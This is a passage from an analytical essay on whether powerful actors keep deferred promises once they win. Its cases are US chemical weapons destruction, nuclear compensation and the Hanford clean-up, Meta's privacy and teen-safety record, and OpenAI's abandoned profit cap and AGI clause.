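Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had the most, finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last chemical weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, at an army depot in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. That was sixteen years after the original deadline and eleven after the extended one. In 1985, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile by 1994.

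Some of the delay came from a dispute over safety rather than from foot-dragging. The army planned to burn the weapons, and people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado feared toxic smoke. They campaigned for years until Congress made the army look for other methods, and the plants there neutralised most of the chemicals instead. The army had obligations to these residents too, and meeting the deadline promised to other countries might have put them in danger. The programme's cost rose from an early estimate of about $2 billion to roughly $40 billion.

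When it became clear that the United States and Russia would miss the Chemical Weapons Convention's 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles, the other members required both countries to set new completion dates and report regularly on progress, but did not punish them. The deadline still mattered because both governments had to explain every year why they had not finished.

Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than nuclear weapons. Troops with masks and suits can survive them, the wind can blow them back on the attacker, and many of the American ones were old and leaking. Both superpowers also still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The treaty's deadlines and inspections therefore don't fully explain why countries gave up chemical weapons, and the nuclear powers would probably never have signed an equivalent treaty about their warheads.

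The Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But its government had hidden part of the programme, and in 2017 it killed dozens of people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors can much more easily confirm that a country has destroyed what it declared than prove that it declared everything.

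### Compensation for the people harmed

The nuclear race also harmed people in the United States. The government exploded about 100 nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and officials assured people living downwind that they were in no danger. Uranium miners, many of them Navajo, worked in badly ventilated tunnels while government doctors studied their health without warning them about the radiation. The government failed in a duty it already owed these people, though nobody had promised them compensation after the race.

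The cancer victims first went to court. In 1984 a federal judge ruled in favour of some of them, but an appeals court overturned the judgment in 1987 because the law protects the government from being sued over policy decisions. Congress then apologised on behalf of the nation in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. The Act allowed people with certain cancers who had lived in listed parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona to claim $50,000, test site workers $75,000 and uranium miners $100,000. The programme eventually paid more than $2.6 billion to over 41,000 claimants.

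The Act left out people who had been downwind of the first test, in New Mexico, and it expired in June 2024. The Senate had voted 69 to 30 that March to renew and widen it, but the House never held a vote. Supporters, including Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, got the renewal and expansion into the large budget law of July 2025.

The renewed programme covers New Mexico, 80 years after the test, and pays $100,000 to people downwind. After inflation, that sum was worth less in 2025 than $50,000 had been in 1990. The programme also covers residents of some areas in Missouri and three other states who became ill after living near waste from the bomb programme. Claimants have only until the end of 2027 to apply. Congress still excluded Guam and the area downwind of the plutonium works at Hanford.

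The people of the Marshall Islands had no vote in American elections. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided a $150 million fund for them, which it regarded as a full settlement. A tribunal created under the same agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, but the fund could not pay most of it.

### Cleaning up Hanford

Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, made the plutonium for the New Mexico test and the Nagasaki bomb, and eventually about two thirds of the plutonium in the American arsenal. Its wartime engineers put the radioactive waste in underground tanks that they expected to last only a couple of decades, leaving permanent disposal for later. When production ended in the late 1980s, Hanford had 177 tanks, which now hold about 56 million gallons of waste. Dozens are known or suspected to have leaked, and some of the waste has reached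 the groundwater.

In 1989 the federal government and Washington State signed an agreement to clean up the site in about 30 years. The main plan was to seal the tank waste in glass, starting in 1999. Engineers ran into serious technical problems, contractors overspent, and the government repeatedly asked for more time. The state sued the federal government in 2008, and judges have since enforced new deadlines. The site produced its first glass from the less radioactive waste in October 2025.

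The government promised to finish this clean-up within 30 years. It missed that deadline, though it may still finish the work very late. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining work would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion and continue into the 2080s. Even the lower figure is about ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, although most of the waste dates from the Cold War. Treatment of the most radioactive waste is not due to begin until about 2033, ninety years after construction started at Hanford.

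## Did internet platforms repair the harms of growth once they had won their markets?

The people who built the large internet platforms had less idea what damage they might do than the engineers at Hanford, who knew that their waste would outlast its tanks. The platform builders rarely promised to repair damage, but they did promise to protect people's personal data, usually when they needed users' trust or a regulator's permission. They later became rich enough to keep those promises easily, so their record is a fair test of what winners do when money is no obstacle. Most of the evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and was called Facebook until 2021.

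### Why platforms race to grow

A telephone is useless to someone who owns the only one, and becomes more useful each time a friend buys one. Economists call this a network effect. A service with n users has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people who could contact each other, so 1,000 users make 499,500 pairs, while 500 users make 124,750, about a quarter as many. A newcomer therefore has a good reason to join the larger service, which widens the gap. The formula exaggerates the effect, because most people want to contact only a few of the other users, but it shows why founders wanted to put growth first. Once a person's friends and photographs are all in one place, leaving is hard, which is a form of lock-in.

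A platform that grows large early tends to stay large, but not always. MySpace was the largest social network in the United States in 2006, and Facebook overtook it within three years. People can also use several services at once. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking, because TikTok and YouTube compete for the same users. A platform has "won" when it is huge, profitable and hard to dislodge, even if it still has rivals. Facebook had won by about 2012, when it passed a billion users.

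Facebook's early motto was "move fast and break things". Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2012 that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. His engineers mostly applied the motto to software, where they could often fix a bug within hours, and in 2014 he replaced it with one about stable infrastructure. The campaign group Public Citizen has since turned the phrase against him, saying that his companies broke politics, privacy and children's well-being, which take longer to fix than software.

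Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, defended growth in an internal memo of June 2016 called "The Ugly". "The best products don't win," he wrote. "The ones everyone use win." He acknowledged that connecting people might lead to a death by exposing someone to bullies, or might help terrorists coordinate an attack, and said the company did so anyway. He wrote that connecting people justified all of the company's work on growth, including questionable ways of importing users' contacts.

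When BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, Bosworth said that he didn't agree with it, hadn't agreed with it when he wrote it, and had wanted to start a discussion. Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook strongly disagreed with it. If these accounts are true, the memo is poor evidence of what the company's leaders believed, though it suggests that the reasoning was familiar enough at Facebook for Bosworth to use it to provoke people. Bosworth also went further than the win-first argument, because he didn't say that anyone would repair the harm afterwards.

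### Promises about personal data

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014. Jan Koum, a WhatsApp co-founder, assured users that nothing would change for them. In April, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned both companies to honour WhatsApp's privacy promises. Facebook told the European Commission, whose approval it needed, that it could not reliably match people's WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal in October.

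In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising, but new users could not opt out. The European Commission found that matching WhatsApp and Facebook accounts had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, told Forbes in 2018 that Facebook had coached him to say that merging the data would be very difficult.

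Facebook had to start keeping its promise to WhatsApp's users when the merger closed, and it broke the promise within two years. The fine was about half of one per cent of the price Facebook paid for WhatsApp, and the Commission let the merger stand. This is close to the worked game in which a player loses 5 by breaking a promise and 20 by keeping it.

Google kept a similar promise for longer. In 2008 it completed its purchase of DoubleClick, a company that placed advertisements on other firms' websites and used small files called cookies to follow people from site to site. Critics feared that Google would attach these browsing records to names. Google promised in its privacy policy not to combine DoubleClick's cookie data with information that identified people unless they opted in. The FTC had cleared the purchase in December 2007 without making any such promise binding.

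In the summer of 2016 Google deleted that sentence, as Julia Angwin reported for ProPublica that October. The new policy said that, depending on a user's settings, Google might link activity on other sites to personal information. Google asked existing users to agree to the change but switched it on by default for new accounts. Google can fairly say that it sought consent from the people who had heard the promise, but it kept the promise only in part because new users got a weaker version.

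The FTC accused Facebook of repeatedly making public what it had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The final order, issued in August 2012, legally required the company to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to submit to outside assessments every two years for twenty years.

In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million people through a quiz app that about 270,000 had installed, because the app also collected data about their friends. The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, partly by letting apps collect friends' data. It also found that Facebook had used phone numbers provided for account security to target advertisements. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had ever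 imposed but less than a quarter of the company's 2018 profit. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, arguing that it did too little to change the business or to hold Zuckerberg responsible.

In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), the lawyer Dina Srinivasan argued that Facebook offered good privacy while it was competing with MySpace and others, then withdrew it as users ran out of alternatives. Facebook's experiment with voting fits her account. In 2009, after a revolt over its terms of service, the company promised users a vote on important policy changes. In December 2012, about 88 per cent of the 670,000 people who voted opposed a package that would abolish the voting system. Facebook went ahead because, under its rules, a vote was binding only if 30 per cent of users took part, which by then meant about 300 million people. The low turnout also gives Facebook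 a defence, since most users showed no sign of caring about the changes.

### Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had a phone before 2014, when foreign companies began selling SIM cards for about $1.50. Within four years about 18 million people there were using Facebook, and for many of them it was practically the whole internet. Myanmar's Buddhist majority had long been hostile to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people to whom the state denied citizenship. Violence between the two communities had killed dozens of people in 2012.

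Facebook received many warnings about how its site was being used in Myanmar. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary maker, met a senior Facebook executive in California to describe the hate speech spreading on the site. In July 2014 a false rape accusation circulated on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

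According to a Reuters investigation of August 2018, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. The company had no office in Myanmar. Its automatic translation tool was so poor that it translated a post calling for the killing of all Muslims in the country into an English remark about a rainbow.

In August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police posts, and the army responded with mass killing, rape and arson. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, estimated that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently in the first month. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. The army spread its own propaganda on Facebook through hundreds of soldiers, who ran pages that posed as fan sites for pop stars and other entertainment. Facebook removed the army chief's account in August 2018, on the day that United Nations investigators published their findings and called the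 company's response "slow and ineffective".

Facebook admitted in November 2018, after publishing an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. By then it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers, as Zuckerberg had more or less promised the US Senate that April. If each reviewer cost $50,000 a year, the team cost $5 million a year, which Facebook earned in under three hours in 2017. The company could have afforded them in 2014. Nobody can say how many lives they would have saved, since the army planned and carried out the killing, and persecution of the Rohingya began decades before Facebook existed.

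Facebook did much less for the people who had already suffered. Rohingya youth groups in the Bangladeshi camps asked it to pay $1 million towards education as a remedy. Amnesty International, in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), reports that the company refused, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy. Other Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in 2021 for $150 billion. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025, relying on a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Meta has not announced any compensation for the refugees.

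### The growth and decline of safety work

Facebook's hiring after the 2016 American election is the strongest evidence that a dominant platform will spend its profits on safety. Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives' posts might have reached 126 million Americans, and Congress summoned its lawyers. In October 2017 the company promised to double its safety and security workforce from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018, and Zuckerberg told investors that this spending would reduce profits. By the deadline it had more than 30,000 people on the work, many of them contractors. In 2021 it reported that 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that it had spent $13 billion in the area since 2016.

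Facebook spread the effort unevenly across countries. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen released in 2021 indicated that 87 per cent of one budget for detecting misinformation went to the United States, which had less than a tenth of Facebook's daily users. Facebook said the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, many of whom worked in other countries.

Platforms began cutting safety staff in 2022, when advertising slowed and technology companies began layoffs. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, that October. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30 per cent and its safety engineers by about 80 per cent. Meta broke up a team that had studied the possible harms of new products, and cut about 21,000 jobs across the company in two rounds. But in January 2024 Meta still counted about 40,000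 people working on safety and security, so its total in those areas may not have fallen.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, which had started a month after the 2016 election. Volunteers would instead add notes to misleading posts. Meta also relaxed its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender, and narrowed its automatic searches to look only for serious violations. Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had been politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

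This defence has some force, because people whose lawful posts disappear are also wronged. In its first report under the new rules, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had roughly halved, while bullying and violent content had become slightly more common. But Zuckerberg made the change two weeks before Donald Trump, who had threatened him with prison, returned to the presidency. When reporters asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said it probably was. Political pressure had helped create the fact-checking programme in 2016 and may well have helped end it. Meta broke no promise, since it had never said how long the programme would last.

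### The cases over harm to young users

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research showing that Meta knew Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. State attorneys general began investigating that year and sued Meta in 2023. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, they alleged that Meta knew its practices could harm young people but put growth and revenue first. Scientists disagree about how much harm social media does. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

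Juries began to decide the question for particular cases in March 2026. In New Mexico's suit against Meta, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty. The next day a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who became addicted to their services as a child. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) saw that verdict as the end of the industry's "free rein". The damages were $6 million, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. In May Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled with a Kentucky school district that had sought more than $60 million. They did not disclose the terms, and 1,200 similar cases remained, Fortune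 (2026) reported.

In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, compared the psychological harm Meta's platforms cause children to pollution from factories. He ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict AI chatbots and put warnings on its platforms, but set no deadline (PBS NewsHour, 2026). He also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. He refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Meta said it would appeal.

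Twelve days later, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, where Zuckerberg was due to testify. On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta settled with almost every state. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day. Headlines gave the cost as $17 billion or $18 billion because Meta's figure includes a separate deal with Texas worth more than $1 billion. The main settlement covers the following.

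| Part of the settlement | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who joined | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not Florida or New Mexico |
| Money | $12.1 billion guaranteed over ten years, and about $5 billion more if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments |
| Claims it ends | State consumer-protection claims and claims under the federal law on children's data |
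| Claims it leaves open | Those of individuals, schools, school districts and other government bodies |
| Limits on use | Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and none from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees |
| How long it lasts | Ten years for most terms, but five for the limits on use unless rivals join |
| Checks | An independent auditor reviews compliance every year for five years |

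Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement gives private citizens no new right to sue if Meta violates it, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains. The money goes to the states, which can spend it on youth programmes and mental health, so none of it goes directly to the young people whose experiences were the basis of the case.

The full payment equals about three months of Meta's profit, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). Relative to the company's earnings, that is about the same as the FTC's 2019 penalty. The Center for Digital Democracy estimates that, spread over ten years, the payment equals roughly ten days' profit a year. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the four states at the trial had been seeking about $200 billion in penalties,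 although plaintiffs seldom get what they ask for.

The changes to the products may matter more. Meta must hide the number of likes from teenagers by default, silence most notifications during school hours, and offer a feed that its algorithms have not personalised. But teenagers have to choose that feed themselves, and most people never change a default setting. A critic cited in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the settlement also leaves infinite scroll alone. New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that his state had won stronger protections in court, including a ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. Civil liberties groups, by contrast, fear that stricter age checks will make Meta collect more data about everybody, and that rules about sexual content could block material for gay teenagers.

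The settlement also contains a new deferred commitment. If YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, Meta will extend the night-time block to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and tighten the daily limit. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives the tighter limit as one hour, but Meta (2026) gives it as one hour per app, which would allow a teenager who uses both Facebook and Instagram two hours in total.

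Meta says it is waiting because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is plausible, and Gan's model of three AI companies shows why a rule that binds every competitor can achieve more than one company's restraint. Waiting also suits Meta, which would lose users' time to its rivals if it acted alone. The promise has not yet taken effect, and whether it ever does depends on two companies that did not sign it.

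### Companies or courts?

Meta presents the settlement as part of its long-standing efforts to support teenagers. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) instead credits years of pressure from families, campaigners and attorneys general, and the dates mostly support EPIC's account. Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which apply stricter settings to teenagers automatically, in September 2024, eleven months after the states sued. Instagram had the means to hide like counts in 2019, when it tested doing so. It made hiding them optional in 2021, but made it the default for American teenagers only under the 2026 settlement. PBS NewsHour reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified at the Oakland trial that Meta was very good at detecting fake accounts but had "no goals, no metrics" for checking users suspected of being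 under 13.

WhatsApp introduced one important protection without a court order. In April 2016 it finished encrypting its users' messages so that neither it nor Facebook could read them. It had more than a billion users by then, and Facebook has since defended the encryption against governments that wanted access. The encryption deprived Facebook of message contents it might have used for advertising. But privacy helped WhatsApp attract users, so the company had a commercial reason to provide it. It had no such reason to provide Burmese-speaking reviewers or a two-hour limit.

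Regulators and courts could impose changes that the companies had no commercial reason to make, but they were slow and could act only for people they represented. Most American attorneys general are elected by voters, many of whom have teenage children. The Rohingya could not vote in the United States and were not citizens of Myanmar, and their lawsuit never reached a jury. The new limits came late even for Americans. A girl who was fourteen when newspapers published Meta's research in 2021 is nineteen now, too old for the limits to protect her, and she would have to sue Meta herself to get any money from it.

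## Have AI companies kept their promises to share the gains?

OpenAI promised to share its profits with all of humanity, a promise Meta never made to Facebook's users. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, years before the company had any profits, they explained in writing how much investors could earn and who would get the rest.

### The profit cap

By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money but would remain under the control of the nonprofit's board. Each investor's return had a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time.

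OpenAI's cap on investor returns was a deferred commitment to humanity. Once investors reached their caps, further returns would go to the nonprofit, which would hold the money on humanity's behalf. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later gave a second purpose for the cap, which was that a company able to earn without limit might be tempted to release something catastrophically dangerous.

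The cap would cost investors money only if OpenAI succeeded enormously. A fund could have made thirty times its money, an excellent return, without reaching the cap. That made the promise easy to give in 2019, and OpenAI also left itself some room to change the terms by saying that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that cites press reports from 2023, the caps were due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double them in under four years.

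### What replaced the cap

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). That December, OpenAI proposed making the nonprofit a separate charity with no control over the business. Former employees and other critics urged the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is registered, to stop the plan. Both officials have the power to supervise charities.

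In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company, but it still planned to remove the cap on profits. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Sam Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". Now that the field had many strong companies, he wanted a normal structure in which everyone held stock.

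The change took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation will get additional shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI has not said how many.

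The attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the plan, compares the new arrangement with the previous one in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019–2025 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus possible extra shares |
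| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can halt a release on safety grounds |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |

Public pressure improved the deal, although much of the jump from $30 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's rising valuation. The Foundation's control may also be weaker than it looks. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Not For Private Gain adds that rewarding the Foundation for tenfold growth gives it a reason to prefer speed when caution might be wiser.

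Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* offers a good reply to Altman's explanation, arguing that the caps mattered only if OpenAI did extremely well. If no company was going to dominate, investors' returns would probably never have reached the caps, so investors had little reason to fight to remove them. Those who insisted on removal presumably saw a real chance of reaching them.

OpenAI could answer that investors dislike complicated terms even when those terms are unlikely to matter. It told California's attorney general that its nonprofit governance had deterred many potential investors. But that complaint concerned control, which OpenAI says the nonprofit has kept, rather than the caps on returns. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that a cap of 100 times the investment didn't really limit fundraising. His point is weaker for later investors, because OpenAI said in 2019 that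 it expected to offer them lower multiples.

OpenAI promised to hand over profits above the cap, but it dropped the promise before any payment was due. This is close to the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. In 2019 the promise required little of OpenAI and made it look different from other technology companies. By 2025 OpenAI needed far more money from investors, and keeping the promise might have cost those investors a great deal.

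### How much did the nonprofit give up?

OpenAI never published the total of all its profit caps, so nobody outside the company knows the exact figure. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes The Information, which put the maximum for the earliest investors at about $100 billion. Employees and later investors also had claims. A cap that rose by 20 per cent a year would be about fifteen times as high by 2040.

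This comparison assumes that the caps on payouts to everyone but the nonprofit add up to either $500 billion or $2 trillion. It also assumes that OpenAI eventually pays out its whole value to its owners, issues no more shares, and is worth the same under either structure. Under the old structure, the nonprofit gets 2 per cent of payouts until everyone else has reached their cap, and everything after that. Under the new one, it gets 26 per cent of all payouts.

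| Value of OpenAI | Old structure, caps of $500 billion | Old structure, caps of $2 trillion | New structure, without the extra shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.4 trillion | $28.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

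The last value is Obsolete's, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth.

At OpenAI's 2025 valuation, its new structure is worth thirteen times as much to the nonprofit as the old one. The old structure becomes better for the nonprofit at valuations above about $680 billion with the lower caps, or $2.7 trillion with the higher ones. Above those valuations, the extra shares make up only part of the difference. At $5 trillion, the difference is at least $1.7 trillion, while The Information reported that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

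The old terms have the higher expected payout even if the chance of enormous success is small. If OpenAI ends up worth either $500 billion or $30.9 trillion, that chance needs to be only more than about 0.6 per cent, assuming the higher caps and leaving out the extra shares. A charity might still reasonably prefer a large, fairly safe stake to a small chance of trillions.

OpenAI's best defence is that it would have been worth less with the caps in place. If the caps had deterred investors and OpenAI had reached only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received at most $500 billion in this example, compared with $1.3 trillion from an uncapped company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI did raise enormous sums while the caps still existed, but some of that money came from investors who expected the caps to be removed.

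### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman, accusing them of breaking a charitable trust. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, so there was no trust to enforce.

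On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI after two hours of deliberation. The jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal.

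Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* describes the dispute over dates, in which Musk said that the breach was complete, or at least known to him, only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's May 2025 letter, which called the capped-profit structure "current". The case also shows that a deferred commitment can be hard to enforce, because a donor who sues early may have no broken promise to point to, and one who waits may miss the deadline for suing.

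### The limit on Microsoft's rights

In addition to sharing money, OpenAI promised that its nonprofit would govern AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would have no right to the new systems, and the nonprofit could decide not to sell them at all.

The arrangement needed a test for AGI. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves much open to dispute. Willison describes a 2023 agreement, reported by The Information, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, the $100 billion mentioned above. The promise to put humanity ahead of investors would therefore have taken effect only once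 OpenAI could pay those investors in full.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any announcement of AGI. They also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI, which removed most of the original protection. AGI would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some of Microsoft's rights to research. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI said that the revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets this as the end of the AGI clause.

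This promise was also dropped before it had to be kept. The contract was between OpenAI and Microsoft, so they could release each other from it. The public was at most a beneficiary, so they didn't need its consent.

### The promise to help a rival

In an even more unusual commitment, the Charter says OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Unlike most deferred commitments, which fall due when the promiser wins, this one falls due when OpenAI is losing. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The 2019 announcement added that OpenAI would merge with such a project even if its investors got nothing.

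*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the Microsoft change, leaves this promise out. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve a pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

In late June 2026, two months after Altman published the new principles, OpenAI still had the Charter on its website with the promise intact. The attorneys general had also required the restructured company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

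OpenAI's promise to help a rival is best judged "not yet due", though OpenAI would decide when it comes due. It can say that no rival is both safer and closer to AGI, and a rival would have trouble proving otherwise. The promise also has a practical problem. In 2018 it was possible to imagine one careful project close to AGI, but if several companies are close, joining one of them leaves the others racing. Altman's argument about a world of many AGI companies therefore applies better to this promise than to the profit cap.

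Gioino reports that OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, dropping the word "safely" and the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. This worried some nonprofit scholars. But the shorter wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, matches the mission in OpenAI's Charter, which still has a section on sharing the benefits broadly.

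### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets worth about $167 billion. It was then the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. It had received most of its wealth only in late October, as shares rather than cash.

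Grants have grown since then. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is not bound by the American law that makes private foundations distribute roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be about $8 billion in its case.

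When OpenAI restructured, its board chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Only $1 billion has been approved so far, but Taylor set no deadline, so the promise is not yet due and could remain so for decades.

OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. All of them are in the United States, although OpenAI's promise was to humanity. Recipients can use any company's AI or none, so the fund doesn't fit Obsolete's prediction that the foundation would spend its money largely on OpenAI's own services for charities and governments.

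### The pledges of Anthropic's founders

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those donations.

A founder with $10 billion would still have $2 billion after keeping the pledge. The pledge covers only the founders' own fortunes, not the much larger holdings of Anthropic's outside investors. Amodei didn't say who would receive the money or when, so it is not yet due and no one could demand payment. A "windfall clause", by contrast, would legally bind a company to share extreme profits.

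Since 2010, more than 200 other very rich individuals and couples have made a similar promise by joining the Giving Pledge, a public commitment to give away at least half of one's wealth in life or by will. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report from the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, found that eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had kept the promise. Anthropic's founders have promised a larger share, but under the terms of Amodei's statement they could wait until they die to give it.

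## Have AI companies slowed down when they said they would?

Besides promising money, AI companies have said they would set aside computing power for safety research and hold back models they can't yet make safe.

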